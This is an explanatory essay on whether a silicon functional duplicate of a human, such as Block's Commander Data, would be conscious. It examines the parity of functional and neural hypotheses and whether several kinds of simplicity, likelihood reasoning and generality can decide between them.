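# Simplicity and inference to the best explanation as reasons to think a silicon duplicate of a human is conscious

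## The silicon duplicate and the two hypotheses about it

The silicon duplicate is an imaginary being that philosophers of mind use to test theories of consciousness. It behaves like a human, and its inner states cause one another and its behaviour in the same way a human's do, but its brain is made of silicon chips instead of living cells. Philosophers disagree about whether it would feel anything. One hypothesis is that consciousness depends on how a system is organised, in which case the duplicate is conscious. The other is that consciousness depends on the biology that carries out this organisation in humans, in which case it is not. Observing humans seems unable to settle the question, because they have both the organisation and the biology. Some philosophers have therefore turned to other considerations, mainly simplicity and explanatory merit. The best-known version of the case comes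 from Ned Block's *The Harder Problem of Consciousness* (2002), and later writers have largely kept his description.

### Consciousness, realism and naturalism

"Consciousness" here means phenomenal consciousness. A state is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like for a subject to be in it. In an interview in *The Nature of Subjective Experience* (McLaughlin and Sobrado, 2026), Brian McLaughlin, one of Block's main critics on the silicon duplicate, gives the examples of seeing and hearing, aches and itches, mental images, feelings such as fear, and moods such as boredom. He remarks that a rock undergoes acceleration, but this does not feel like anything to the rock. The subject does not have to attend to the state for it to be conscious. If two people are in pain and only one is reflecting on it, Block counts both as conscious in this sense.

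Other mental capacities raise no comparable difficulty. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *The Hard Problem of Consciousness*, a system counts as learning if it alters its behaviour appropriately in response to stimulation. A silicon duplicate of a human therefore learns, even though its parts are different from ours. Some philosophers think pain is similar. They think we can work out, just by analysing our concepts, that being in pain is being in a state that has certain causes and effects, or one that represents certain things. Block calls this position deflationism. For a deflationist who analyses pain by its causes and effects, the puzzle about the duplicate hardly arises.

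Block is a phenomenal realist, which means he holds that consciousness is real and that no armchair analysis in terms of function, thought or representation captures it. A phenomenal realist may still expect science to identify consciousness with something physical or functional, as chemists identified water with H2O. Phenomenal realists also allow that we may be unable to find out whether some beings are conscious, even if we know everything about how those beings think and function.

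Block combines this with an unusually mild naturalism, on which consciousness has a scientific nature *by default*. A view is the default when it is the only one that our background knowledge gives us rational grounds to believe tentatively, and later findings can override it. Block thinks the indirect evidence that consciousness has a physical basis is impressive, but the direct evidence is slight. He counts physics, chemistry, biology, computational theory and parts of psychology among the relevant sciences. He excludes any psychology that explicitly involves consciousness, because otherwise the scientific nature of consciousness might turn out to be consciousness.

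Block's naturalism also covers similarities. If two beings both feel pain, the naturalist presumes that some shared scientific property explains the similarity. This is easy to accept for two humans, but Block designed his silicon duplicate to share as little as possible with us at the level where one would look for such a property.

### Realisers, and how closely a duplicate matches us

Block explains realisation with the example of a sleeping pill. The pill is dormitive, which means it has some property or other that causes sleep. Being a barbiturate is one such property, but a pill with a quite different chemistry could also be dormitive. Dormitivity is a second-order property, the property of having some further property with a certain effect, and being a barbiturate is one of its realisers. A functional account of pain has the same form. On this account, to be in pain is to be in some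 state or other that injury typically causes and that typically causes moaning, distress and avoidance. A neural state plays this role in a human being and so realises pain, while a state of the chips plays it in the duplicate.

However, a state may play the role of pain without being pain. Block distinguishes realising the role from constituting the mental state. A creature might have an ersatz pain, a state that does everything pain does but lacks the feeling. The physical state that realised the role in that creature would then not constitute pain. So the duplicate shows at most that different materials can play the role, and it remains in dispute whether they can also constitute the feeling.

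How much the duplicate has in common with us depends on which causal relations one counts. A merely superficial duplicate (Block's word is "isomorph") shares only the causal relations that common sense recognises and whatever follows from them by logic or the laws of nature. It will moan when hurt, because it is common sense that pain makes people moan. But it need not obey the Weber-Fechner law, which is not part of common sense. Under that law, the smallest difference a person can notice between two stimuli grows with the intensity of the stimuli. Phillips, reviewing *Blockheads! Essays on Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, distinguishes this duplicate from a closer copy, the psychofunctional duplicate, which shares every causal relation that a completed psychology would specify but could still have chips for a brain.

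### Commander Data

Block's merely superficial duplicate is Commander Data, an android officer in the television series *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. In one episode, a court must decide whether to let a man take Data apart when the man may be unable to reassemble him. Block disregards Data's superior reasoning and weaker emotions, then builds up a specification meant to exclude anything that would by itself discredit the idea that Data is conscious.

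Data matches us in common-sense organisation, and we have no reason to think that the match goes deeper. In particular, we have no reason to think that our conscious states and his counterparts of them share a unified physical property that could underlie a shared feeling. They do share the disjunctive property of having either our realiser or his. No stipulation can exclude that property, and a view called disjunctivism appeals to it.

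Block also stipulates that Data's realisers share no properties with our brain mechanisms except those, such as having molecules, that we also share with plainly mindless things like toasters. Without this condition, the state that plays the role of pain in Data could turn out to be the one that regulates the pituitary gland in us, and all his other realisers could likewise be states that occur in humans without any feeling. Block thinks this would not prove that Data feels nothing, since the surroundings of those states would differ from ours, but it would cancel, or at least weaken, the reason for thinking him conscious.

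Data also has no part that is itself a functional duplicate of us and whose activity keeps him running. This distinguishes him from an older example of Block's, which Pautz and Stoljar reproduce in *Themes in Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, in which a billion people linked by two-way radios do the work of a brain for one artificial body. Many readers immediately feel that such a system has no experiences of its own, and Block doesn't want a reaction like that to settle the case of Data. If someone thinks of another realisation that would sway our judgment, he promises to add a condition that excludes it. The etched silicon chips are only his example of a brain that meets the conditions.

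### The two hypotheses

In *The China Brain* (1978), an extract from his early attack on functionalism, Block contrasts the thesis that pain is a functional state with the thesis that it is a physical state. Applied to consciousness, these theses give the two hypotheses about the duplicate. The functional hypothesis is that a conscious state is a functional state, so any being with the right organisation has it. The neural hypothesis is that a conscious state is a neurobiological state, so a being without that biology lacks it.

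The neural hypothesis implies that Commander Data feels nothing. Whether the functional hypothesis implies that he is conscious depends on how much detail "the right organisation" includes. If the organisation known to common sense is enough, a view Block calls superficialism, then Data is conscious. If consciousness requires the organisation that a completed psychology would describe, then Data is not conscious, because he is a *merely* superficial duplicate of us, but a closer silicon copy would be. One could even identify consciousness with everything our brain states cause and undergo, including their physiological effects. No silicon being could match us in all of that, and Block points out that this proposal would beg the question against Data.

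Balog, in *Hard, Harder, Hardest*, uses an example to show how much these options differ. In humans, a phenomenal state P occurs together with a neural state N and two functional states, F1 and F2, both of which N realises. In the example, only humans have N, humans and fish have F1, and humans, fish and robots have F2. If P is N, fish and robots never have it. If P is F1, fish have it and robots do not, and if P is F2, all three have it. Since N, F1 and F2 always occur together in humans, human cases seem to fit each identification equally well. The later arguments depend on this parity claim.

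Consciousness might also turn out not to be physical. Block's naturalist sets dualism aside only because it conflicts with a default assumption.

### Explanation, simplicity and tie-breakers

Inference to the best explanation means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence. Block thinks we accept scientific identities, such as that water is H2O, in this way. Ice floats because the molecules of frozen H2O form an open lattice that is less dense than the liquid. This explains the behaviour of *ice* only if water is H2O and freezing is the formation of the lattice. If these were merely correlated, we could explain only why something correlated with frozen water floats on something correlated with liquid water. McLaughlin applies the same reasoning to the mind, as McLaughlin and Sobrado report. He thinks that if neuroscientists found a brain state that people are in exactly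 when they have a certain experience, the best explanation of the correlation would be that the brain state is the experience. A functionalist can reply that a functional state which always accompanies that brain state is an equally good candidate for being the experience.

Parsimony means preferring, other things being equal, the hypothesis that is simpler in some specified respect. The respect needs specifying because a hypothesis can be simple in one respect and complex in another. For example, it may assume few kinds of property but need many laws to connect them.

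A tie-breaker is a consideration, other than fit with the evidence, for choosing between hypotheses that fit equally well. Parsimony can serve as one, and so can generality. Phillips asks whether we should not, other things being equal, prefer the boldest and most general high-level theory consistent with the data. If so, he suggests, the theory that ties consciousness to psychofunctional organisation looks like a better bet than a biological one. This would be a reason to think that a copy close enough to share our psychofunctional organisation is conscious, but it would not extend to Commander Data, who need not share it.

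### The harder problem

The "hard problem" is the difficulty of explaining why a certain brain state goes with a certain feeling, or with any feeling at all. Block's "harder problem" concerns what we could know about beings unlike us. Data's functional likeness to us is a reason to think him conscious, but the case of the pituitary states shows that further discoveries could cancel such a reason even if the likeness remained. His fundamentally different physical make-up is not in itself a ground for rational belief that he lacks consciousness. Block concludes that we do not know whether Data is conscious and have no conception of a ground for rational belief either way. The science of consciousness has to start from humans and creatures neurologically like them, and we could extend it to Data on the basis of cases like his only if we already knew whether he is conscious. This is awkward for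 a naturalist who is also a phenomenal realist. As a naturalist, she is inclined to presume that Data is not conscious, because he seems to lack any suitable shared basis, but as a phenomenal realist she has to treat the question as open. Block admits that he has no real argument for the claim about grounds and hopes that the case makes it obvious. He also allows that we may one day acquire the conception we now lack.

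Block uses "ground of rational belief" to mean support that is stronger than a mere reason to believe something but weaker than rational certainty. A ground, unlike a mere reason, is enough for knowledge. For example, a suspect's motive is a reason to think he committed the crime, but it isn't enough for anyone to know that he did. We have much better support than this for thinking that other human beings are conscious. As Balog notes, other people share with us all the neural and functional states that might turn out to be consciousness, so the choice between hypotheses affects whether we should count Data as conscious, but not whether we should count them.

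Block does not always keep reasons and grounds separate. He grants that Data's silicon brain may be a reason to think him unconscious and denies only that it is a ground, but near the end of his paper he writes that we have no evidence at all in either direction. Pautz and Stoljar find a related tension in his work as a whole. Elsewhere Block holds that something about our biology, perhaps its electrochemical character, is probably essential to having any experience. This would mean that Data probably has no experiences, but Block does not draw that conclusion. Separating reasons from grounds removes part of the conflict, since a person can think it more likely than not that Data feels nothing and still have no ground for believing that he feels nothing. It does not explain why Block declines to say even that Data probably has no experiences.

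The distinction between reasons and grounds matters for any argument from simplicity, because simplicity may give us a reason to prefer one hypothesis without giving us a ground for believing it. Someone might adopt the simpler hypothesis as the better guess about Data while admitting that she does not know it to be true, which is compatible with Block's main claim. To refute him, she would have to show that simplicity or explanatory merit can give us knowledge. Block can't dismiss this attempt out of hand, because he traces our acceptance of "water is H2O" to the same kind of inference. If the evidence from human beings favors neither hypothesis, we therefore need to ask whether simplicity or explanatory merit may decide between them, and whether the result would be a ground for believing something about Data or only a reason.

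## Why the human evidence fits both hypotheses

According to the parity claim, the functional and the neural hypothesis explain the human evidence equally well. This may seem surprising, because neuroscientists have learned a good deal about which brain events accompany which experiences, and one might expect their findings to favour the neural hypothesis. The argument that they do not has four premises:

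1. Our evidence about the physical basis of consciousness comes from humans and from animals with similar brains.
2. When a neural state occurs in a human, every functional state that it realises occurs too.
3. If a neural state always accompanies a certain experience, at least one of the functional states it realises occurs in humans only when that neural state does.
4. Introspection does not reveal whether the experience is the neural state or the functional state.

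If these are all true, a neural state and a functional state accompany the experience equally reliably, and we cannot tell by introspection which of them the experience is.

### From one neural state to several candidates

More than twenty years after he introduced Commander Data, Block still held that we have no choice but to extrapolate from ourselves when judging any alien being. He said so in a 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll about his own paper, *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025). He added that we could extrapolate from the computations our brains perform or from the "sub-computational" processes that carry them out, and "we just don't know which".

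The premise about realisation is a matter of logic and needs no experimental support. If a person is in neural state N, and N has the causes and effects that define a functional state, then the person is also in that functional state, just as a barbiturate is dormitive because it causes sleep.

Whether the functional state ever occurs in humans without N is an empirical question. Suppose a second neural state, M, could also play the functional role in humans. If researchers found that people in M lacked the experience, they could conclude that the experience is not the functional state. Balog accepts that some functional states may occur without the experience in this way. But she finds it very plausible that, for at least some functional states, N is the only realiser in humans that the laws of nature allow. In humans, these states would correlate with the experience as closely as N does.

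F1 and F2, the functional states in her example of the fish and the robots, are both of this kind. The table shows what follows from identifying the phenomenal state P with each candidate. The human evidence is the same in every row, but the consequences for other creatures differ.

| If P is identical to | Does it accompany P in every human? | Can fish have P? | Can robots have P? |
|---|---|---|---|
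| N | Yes | No | No |
| F1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| F2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

So rejecting the identification with N does not settle whether a robot feels anything. Balog expects brain research to narrow the range of candidates considerably, but probably not to one.

Block gives Carroll an example from the psychologist Marisa Carrasco and her colleagues, who found that a thing looks slightly bigger when a person attends to it. Each neuron in the early visual cortex responds to a small area of space, called its receptive field. When someone attends to a spot, nearby receptive fields shift to cover it, so more neurons respond to it than before. This makes the thing look bigger if the "labelled line" hypothesis, a further assumption about how the brain uses these signals, is correct.

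This result encourages Block because it uses neurons to explain how something looks. A functionalist can accept the whole explanation, but she will say that the important fact is that more of the system's channels now carry information from the attended spot, and that chips could be connected in the same way. No experiment on human subjects could decide between the two descriptions, because any human whose receptive fields shift also undergoes the change in the flow of information.

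The evidence for whole theories also fits both hypotheses. On the global workspace theory, perceptual information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to all the mechanisms that use it, such as those for reasoning, deciding and reporting. Its supporters describe the broadcast partly in neural terms and locate it in the frontal cortex. However, *Theories of Consciousness* points out that nothing in the model requires the electrochemical signals that neurons use, and silicon computers could have the same architecture. This makes the theory a form of functionalism. In *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness*, Block (2001) describes the physicalist alternative, on which consciousness is the biological phenomenon that implements the global availability of information, not the availability itself. Evidence that broadcasting accompanies consciousness in humans therefore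 supports both views.

### Why introspection does not choose

Being in pain does not help a person work out what pain is. Balog's explanation starts from how we think about our experiences. We attend to the pain itself and think of it as *this* feeling, without using a description such as "the state that makes people moan" or "the state in which these neurons fire". Such a thought contains no neural or functional description, so we cannot find out by reflecting on it which description is true of the feeling.

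The philosopher David Papineau, whose view Balog discusses, holds that if N and a functional state F are both present whenever a human thinks "this feeling", nothing makes the thought about one rather than the other. On his view, our concept of pain does not refer determinately to either state, so there is no fact about whether a functional duplicate with a different physical make-up is in pain. There is a definite fact about how the duplicate feels, but our word "pain" is too vague to settle whether that counts as pain. If he is right, the question that the parity claim is about has no answer.

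Balog objects that this kind of vagueness would be very unusual. Scientists once used "heat" for both temperature and the total amount of heat in a body, and when they noticed the ambiguity, they replaced the concept with two new ones. We could not refine "this feeling" in the same way, because only a neural or functional description would separate N from F. She also argues that a definite state cannot be identical to two different states. If pain is a definite state, as the phenomenal realist believes, then at most one of N and F is pain.

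Her own proposal is that a thought about one's present pain contains the pain, much as a sentence in quotation marks contains the words it is about. Only conscious states can be present in the mind for a person to attend to, so the thought picks out whichever state the pain is. If pain is N, the thought contains N and refers to it, but the thinker cannot tell this from the thought. On this account, introspection picks out the right state without revealing whether it is neural or functional, as the parity claim requires. A phenomenal realist can therefore hold that there is a fact about whether the duplicate is conscious and that introspection will not uncover it.

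### Laws of consciousness and laws of the realiser

Perhaps correlations are too crude and we should look for laws instead. Block considers the suggestion that scientists might discover the laws that govern human consciousness and then find that Commander Data's corresponding states obey them. Such a finding looks like good evidence that Data is conscious.

Block replies that Data cannot obey all the laws that we do, because his brain works on different principles. Two computers can perform the same computations and still differ in how long they take, or in how they fail when the air is humid or a magnet is nearby. Similarly, Data's states will obey some of the laws that ours obey and break others. We then need to know whether the laws he breaks are laws of consciousness or only laws of the human realiser, because breaking laws of the realiser would not be evidence either way about whether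 he feels anything.

In other areas we can make this distinction. Block mentions to Carroll that people who do sums by imagining an abacus tend to be wrong by five, while people who imagine written digits go wrong when they carry. Both groups are still doing arithmetic. We can attribute their different errors to their methods because we already know what addition is, but we lack this independent knowledge of consciousness.

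Block's main example is a law that links the strength of a stimulus to how strong it feels. In all the human senses, the relation is a power function:

felt strength = *k* × (stimulus strength)^*a*

Here *k* is a constant that depends on the units, and the exponent *a* differs from one sense to another. (Block calls the function exponential, but in an exponential function the stimulus strength would be the exponent.) Researchers measure felt strength by asking people to judge it. The law holds for sensations such as the brightness of lights, how full a person's mouth feels as an experimenter adds wads of paper, and how painful labour is as the contractions grow.

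If, for illustration, the exponent is one half and *k* is 1, lights of strength 1, 4 and 16 have felt strengths of 1, 2 and 4 for a human. Each fourfold increase in the light doubles its felt brightness. In Data, each fourfold increase might instead add one unit to whatever corresponds to felt brightness, giving values of 1, 2 and 3. He and the human would still agree that stronger lights are brighter, which is all that common sense requires of them. They would differ only in the pattern of increase, which people discover by experiment.

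We could take this difference in two ways. If the power law is a law of consciousness, then Data's states are not conscious. If it is a law of how human nervous systems realise consciousness, then he may have experiences that grow at a different rate from ours. To decide between these, we would have to know whether a being that breaks the power law, as Data does, can be conscious. As Block says, we cannot settle what kind of law it is without also settling whether Data is conscious.

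It would not help much if Data did obey the law. The experiment would show that his *reports* have the same mathematical form as ours, and Block points out that a being without consciousness might share some of the laws of consciousness. Explaining why the law holds in nature would not be enough either. The psychologist Roger Shepard argued in unpublished lectures that we should expect a power law in any creature that evolved naturally. His argument might lead us to expect the law in an octopus, but it leaves open whether an artificial being could be conscious without obeying it.

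We can't separate the two kinds of law by how general they are. The exponent changes from sense to sense while the form of the law stays the same, so the exponents may depend on the particular sense organs. The shared form could come from consciousness, but it could just as well come from neurons, since all the human senses rely on them. Testing this would require a conscious being without neurons, and whether a silicon duplicate would be one is the question at issue.

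### What equal fit does to the odds

Probability theory gives a simple way to state the parity claim. The likelihood of some evidence on a hypothesis is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. To update our confidence in two rival hypotheses, we multiply the odds we began with by the ratio of the likelihoods:

new odds = old odds × (likelihood on the functional hypothesis ÷ likelihood on the neural hypothesis)

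Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the human evidence has a likelihood of 0.9 on both the functional and the neural hypothesis. Someone who starts with a probability of 0.8 for the functional hypothesis and 0.2 for the neural hypothesis multiplies each by 0.9 and gets 0.72 and 0.18. Dividing these by their total, 0.9, gives 0.8 and 0.2 again, so her confidence has not changed. By the same calculation, someone who starts with 0.5 for each ends with 0.5 for each. A hundred more experiments of the same kind would not change either person's probabilities, so they would be no closer to agreement.

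Neuroscientists can find out how many realisers the functional state has in humans without assuming anything about consciousness. Once they know that N is the only one, the likelihoods are equal, because both hypotheses lead us to expect the experience exactly when N occurs. Without this background knowledge, a defender of the neural hypothesis might object that the functional state could have had several realisers in humans, and that on the functional hypothesis it would then be a coincidence that the experience occurs only with N. The likelihoods would also be unequal if another realiser were found in humans.

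Equal likelihoods do not determine the prior probabilities. Block tells Carroll that we have no reason to favour either basis for extrapolating from ourselves, and that if he had to assign probabilities he would say "50% for each". The parity claim is weaker than this, because it is compatible with priors of 0.8 and 0.2. Block calls his own side's view, that consciousness has some necessary biological condition, equally plausible, and adds that he does not have really strong evidence for it.

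Dividing probability equally between the hypotheses does not give a robot a probability of 0.5 of being conscious. If we assign 0.5 to Balog's candidate N and 0.25 each to F1 and F2, the probability that fish can have P is 0.5 and the probability that robots can have it is 0.25. If we give each candidate one third, these become two thirds and one third. The human evidence does not favour either division. Anyone who thinks that simpler hypotheses deserve more confidence at the outset could try to use simplicity to settle how to assign the probabilities.

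### How fine the functional role has to be

The parity claim requires only that *some* functional state occurs in humans exactly when N does. The human evidence can still count against other functional hypotheses, especially those that identify an experience with the coarse role common sense gives it. If a person could have an experience without that role, or the role without the experience, the experience would not be that role. McLaughlin, for instance, thinks that people sometimes do have experiences without the usual role.

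Block has a different argument against superficialism, the view that consciousness is the common-sense organisation we share with Data. Suppose psychologists discover that pain makes sounds seem higher in pitch. If pain is a disposition to say "ouch" and do the other things common sense expects, that may help explain why people in pain say "ouch", but it does not explain the change in pitch. There is no good reason why the effects of pain that common sense knows about should need a different kind of explanation from the rest. Block does not consider this argument conclusive, but he thinks superficialists must find explanatory advantages that outweigh it.

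This objection does not apply to functionalism in general. A functionalist can include the effect on hearing in the role, and her account then explains the change in pitch just as well as the neural hypothesis does. If researchers find that N tracks the experience better than her revised role does, she can add to the role whatever causes and effects distinguish N from other states in humans. The blog post *Does consciousness require biology?*, a commentary on Block's 2025 paper, argues more generally that any realiser of a role will fill some causal role at a lower level. On this view, the dispute is about which level of organisation matters for consciousness.

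According to the post, Block admits that it is debatable whether the realisers are themselves computational, but he thinks we will eventually reach something non-computational if we look at lower and lower levels. This is a reply to people who identify consciousness with computation. It is less effective against functionalism as a whole, which Block describes to Carroll as a much broader doctrine about how states affect one another, because a process that computes nothing still has causes and effects, and a functionalist can include them in a functional role.

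However, each revision makes the role harder for anything made of silicon to fill. In the end the functionalist reaches the total role of N, including all its physiological effects, which no silicon being could share. She would then agree with the defender of the neural hypothesis that the duplicate feels nothing. So a tie between the two hypotheses bears on whether the duplicate is conscious only if some role is detailed enough to be filled in humans exactly when N occurs, and still general enough for chips to fill. More detailed roles are easy to write down, but it is much harder to show that one of them meets both conditions.

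Such a role may also not be a serious candidate. Balog assumes that not every list of causes and effects specifies a genuine functional state. Genuine states are usually thought to be the ones that figure in laws of nature. If a functionalist adds a clause to her role merely because N happens to meet it, the resulting role may fit the human evidence perfectly without specifying a genuine state. The roles that Balog takes seriously concern how the brain processes information, at a level between its physiology and the causes and effects known to common sense. If one of these roles is filled in humans exactly when N is present, it is a serious alternative to the neural hypothesis.

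The biological view also has stronger and weaker versions. Block tells Carroll that he cares about the brain's mechanisms, not the material they are made of. He allows that something might work as neurons do while using different ions, and that there may even be a way to do it in silicon. This is weaker than the strict neural hypothesis, because it allows that a silicon brain with the right mechanisms could be conscious. Block would then disagree with the functionalist about duplicates that share our psychological organisation but work by different mechanisms.

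The case for consciousness is weaker for Commander Data than for those closer duplicates. He need share with us only the common-sense roles and whatever follows from them, and these are the roles that human evidence is most likely to rule out. If it does, the remaining candidates are N and the more detailed functional states. Data lacks N, and we have no reason to think he has the detailed states. The human evidence would then give us some reason to think he is not conscious, even though it would still be evenly balanced about a closer copy.

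This is not certain. The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin pointed out to Block that superficial equivalence entails a vast number of further properties, perhaps infinitely many, all of which Data shares with us. Some, such as having complex inputs and outputs, also belong to mindless computers and so are poor candidates for consciousness. Block admits that others may be harder to dismiss.

Data's behaviour may also be evidence that he shares more with us than the common-sense roles. In the nineteenth century, scientists worked out the basic structure of human colour vision from ordinary observations, such as that afterimages have the complementary colour and that nothing looks both red and green. They inferred three types of receptor and two opponent channels before anyone had found the physiology. Block takes this to show that, insofar as Data behaves as we do, we have some reason to think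 his colour vision has a similar abstract structure. If so, he may meet more detailed functional conditions than his description suggests.

Block claims that we have no ground for rational belief either way about whether Data is conscious. This could be true even if the evidence counted somewhat against superficialism. But an argument from simplicity that Data is conscious may have to outweigh evidence to the contrary, whereas for a closer silicon copy it may only have to favor one of two hypotheses that fit the human evidence equally well.

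## Kinds of simplicity and what each says about the duplicate

The duplicate is a silicon copy of a human that shares our psychological organisation, and not only the common-sense roles that Commander Data shares. The human evidence seems evenly balanced on whether it is conscious. As before, N is the human neural state that accompanies some experience, and F is a functional state that N realises. Chips realise F in the duplicate, so it has the experience if the experience is F and lacks it if the experience is N.

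Parsimony is also called Ockham's razor, after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, who wrote that "plurality should not be posited without necessity". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the razor as a family of principles. At least five kinds of simplicity could bear on the duplicate.

### Fewer causes, laws or conscious beings

A theory can be simpler because it explains the same events with fewer kinds of cause. This kind of simplicity counts against a dualist who thinks that pain is a non-physical cause of moaning in addition to N and F. It does not help us choose between the functional and neural hypotheses. Their defenders agree that humans have N, that the duplicate has some state of its chips, and that both have F. They disagree only about which of these states is the experience.

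The count changes if we include only mental causes. When a human and the duplicate both moan after an injury, a functionalist can say that pain caused both moans, while a defender of the neural hypothesis has to say that pain caused one and an ersatz pain caused the other. However, the defender can still explain what the two cases have in common, because F occurred in both. The functionalist has an advantage only if similar behaviour requires a shared *conscious* cause, and we cannot establish that by counting causes.

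A second kind of simplicity concerns laws. Some philosophers think that consciousness is not identical to any physical or functional state, but that laws of nature connect it to such states. They would have to choose between the law that whatever has functional state F has the experience and the law that whatever has neural state N has it. Each option is a single law, and which is shorter depends on the vocabulary, so anyone could reverse the result by introducing a new word. If neuroscientists have a name for N, while F needs a long description of inputs, outputs and other inner states, the neural law is shorter. If psychologists have a name for F and we must describe N neuron by neuron, the functional law is shorter.

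The functional law would have an advantage if we already knew that the duplicate was conscious, because a defender of the neural view would then need a second law for the chips, or a single law that mentioned N *or* the chip state. But on the neural hypothesis the duplicate has no experience, so its defender needs neither.

We might instead prefer the theory on which fewer beings are conscious, though this is a weak consideration. It favours the neural hypothesis, since every being with N has F but some beings have F without N, and it sounds the most like Ockham's own words. It is weak because astronomers do not think worse of a theory for implying more stars, and a conscious duplicate would likewise be one more member of a kind we already accept. Also, until somebody builds a duplicate, only real creatures can make a difference to how many conscious beings each hypothesis implies. The fish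 in Balog's example would do so, since they share a functional state with us but not the neural one.

Leaving something out of an explanation is also different from denying that it exists. John Stuart Mill argued that it is pointless to explain an event by A and B together when A is enough. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this a "razor of silence", because someone who explains the event by A alone says nothing about whether B is true. Mill's argument does not support a "razor of denial", which would lead her to conclude that B is false. The psychologist B. F. Skinner used the razor of silence when he left inner states out of his explanations of behaviour without denying that they exist.

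We can explain the duplicate's moaning by its chips without mentioning consciousness, so by the razor of silence, we should leave consciousness out of the explanation. To conclude that the duplicate has no experiences, we would need the razor of denial. But that razor would also lead us to conclude, falsely, that humans have no experiences, because we can explain a human's moaning by N without mentioning that N is conscious.

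### Fewer adjustable assumptions

Statisticians have an exact version of the idea that a theory should make few adjustable assumptions. A model's adjustable parameters are the numbers that a researcher may set so that the model fits her data. A straight line has two, its height and its slope, and a more complicated curve has more. With enough parameters a model can fit any data perfectly, including their accidental irregularities, and it will then often predict new data badly. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed a formula in 1973 that allows for this. In one common form it is:

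estimated predictive accuracy = ln(*L*) − *k*

Here *L* is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting version of the model, ln is the natural logarithm, and *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. In an invented example, suppose a line with two parameters has a log-likelihood of −40 and a curve with six has −38. The curve fits better, but the line scores −42 and the curve −44, so we should expect the line to predict better.

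Once we specify N and F, neither hypothesis contains a number to adjust, because on each the experience occurs exactly when a certain state does. They also fit the human evidence equally well, so they receive equal scores. Both sides have choices to make in specifying N and F. A functionalist can decide how detailed the role should be, and a defender of the biological view can decide how closely a state must resemble ours, as Block does when he allows that neurons might work with different ions. Nobody has proposed a way to count these choices as parameters, and it is unclear which side would have more.

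We would learn little about the duplicate even from a clear difference in scores. Akaike's formula estimates how well a model will predict new data from the same source as the old data. If the old data come from humans, a better score means better predictions about other humans, and the hypotheses do not differ in what they predict about humans.

### Greater generality

A theory is more general here if it applies to a wider range of systems by ignoring more of their details. The functional hypothesis is simpler by this standard because it gives a single account of consciousness in brains and chips. The neural hypothesis also has a consequence for every system, since it implies that those without N lack the experience. The functional hypothesis is more general only in that it counts more kinds of system as having the experience.

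| Kind of simplicity | Hypothesis it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer kinds of cause | Neither | Both sides accept N, F and the chip state. Counting only mental causes would favour the functional hypothesis. |
| Fewer or shorter laws | Neither | Each side needs one law, and length depends on vocabulary. |
| Fewer conscious beings | Neural | Some beings have F without N. |
| Fewer adjustable assumptions | Neither | Fit is equal and neither side has more parameters. |
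| Greater generality | Functional | One account covers brains and chips. |

The two kinds of simplicity that do favour a hypothesis favour different ones. The functional hypothesis counts more systems as conscious, which makes it more general but also means that it posits more conscious beings. So an argument from simplicity has to explain why one of these kinds should matter more than the other.

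Phillips asks why Block stops at biology. In 1978 Block argued that nothing in any psychology we can now conceive of explains how experiences feel, and he took this as a reason to doubt that a psychofunctional duplicate would feel anything. Phillips points out that an opponent could say the same about physiology, since Block himself admits that we do not see how to explain a conscious state by its neurological basis. Block might reply that we at least know that we have brains and are conscious, but we also know that we are made of elementary particles and process information, so this does not single out the biological level. Phillips therefore suggests that we choose the boldest and most general theory consistent with the data.

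It is hard to limit this proposal in the way Phillips wants. Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* orders theories of mind by how much they require of an artificial brain. Block's view is the most demanding. Mainstream functionalism comes next and requires the right internal processing, but allows the brain to be made of anything. Input-output functionalism requires only that the brain's outputs depend on its inputs as ours do, whatever its internal processing. Behaviourism is the least demanding and requires only that the body have the right dispositions to behave.

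Pelczar illustrates the difference with Blockhead, an imaginary being from Block's work. A computer replaces its brain and runs an enormous workbook of spreadsheets. At each moment the computer looks up the current sensory signals in one column, reads from the next column which signals to send to the muscles, and opens the sheet whose number appears in the third. Someone has written the sheets so that the body behaves exactly as it would have with its original brain. Mainstream functionalists think Blockhead has no mind, while input-output functionalists think it has one just like ours.

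Input-output functionalism is more general than psychofunctionalism, so by Phillips's principle it would be the better choice, as long as it is consistent with the data. The data do cause trouble for behaviourism, because a totally paralysed person may have a rich mental life with no disposition to move. But Pelczar's version of the input-output view allows for this, because the person's brain would still produce the right outputs if it received the right inputs. In humans, the internal processing and the input-output pattern also normally occur together, which is the same difficulty we had with N and F.

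An example that Pelczar applies to beliefs shows how little such correlations tell us. When we twist a wooden dowel firmly attached to a magnet, the magnet spins and produces a field. A faster twist produces a stronger field, but it would be a mistake to infer that the dowel would still produce the field if it came loose. We can loosen the dowel and measure the field, but we have no comparable instrument for consciousness. Pelczar's case that a being like Blockhead is conscious rests on a separate argument about replacing part of a person's brain, not on generality.

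Phillips could exclude spreadsheet lookups by adding that a theory must describe a scientifically respectable kind of process, and that looking things up is not one. This is reasonable, but the answer would then depend mainly on a judgment about which processes matter to the mind, and less on generality. He also raises a possibility that casts doubt on his own proposal, which is that consciousness may be like wittiness, a real property but not a scientific kind. If so, the most general scientific theory in the area need not be a theory of consciousness.

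### Generality and probability

Even if generality favoured the functional hypothesis and nothing more liberal, this would not make that hypothesis more likely to be true, as the entailments between the claims show. Assuming N has its normal connections to the senses, the muscles and the rest of the brain, anything with N also has F, but the duplicate has F without N.

Consider first what is *enough* for the experience. A functionalist claims that whatever has F has it. Since everything with N has F, it follows that whatever has N has the experience too. A claim cannot be more probable than something it entails, so:

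P(whatever has F has the experience) ≤ P(whatever has N has the experience)

The more general claim is therefore at most equally probable, and it is less probable for anyone who thinks there is some chance that N is enough and F is not.

Claims about what the experience *requires* behave in the opposite way. If everything that has the experience has N, then everything that has it has F. So:

P(whatever has the experience has N) ≤ P(whatever has the experience has F)

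Here the neural hypothesis makes the riskier claim, that neurons are necessary for consciousness. The functional hypothesis also makes a strong claim, that the right functional organization is sufficient.

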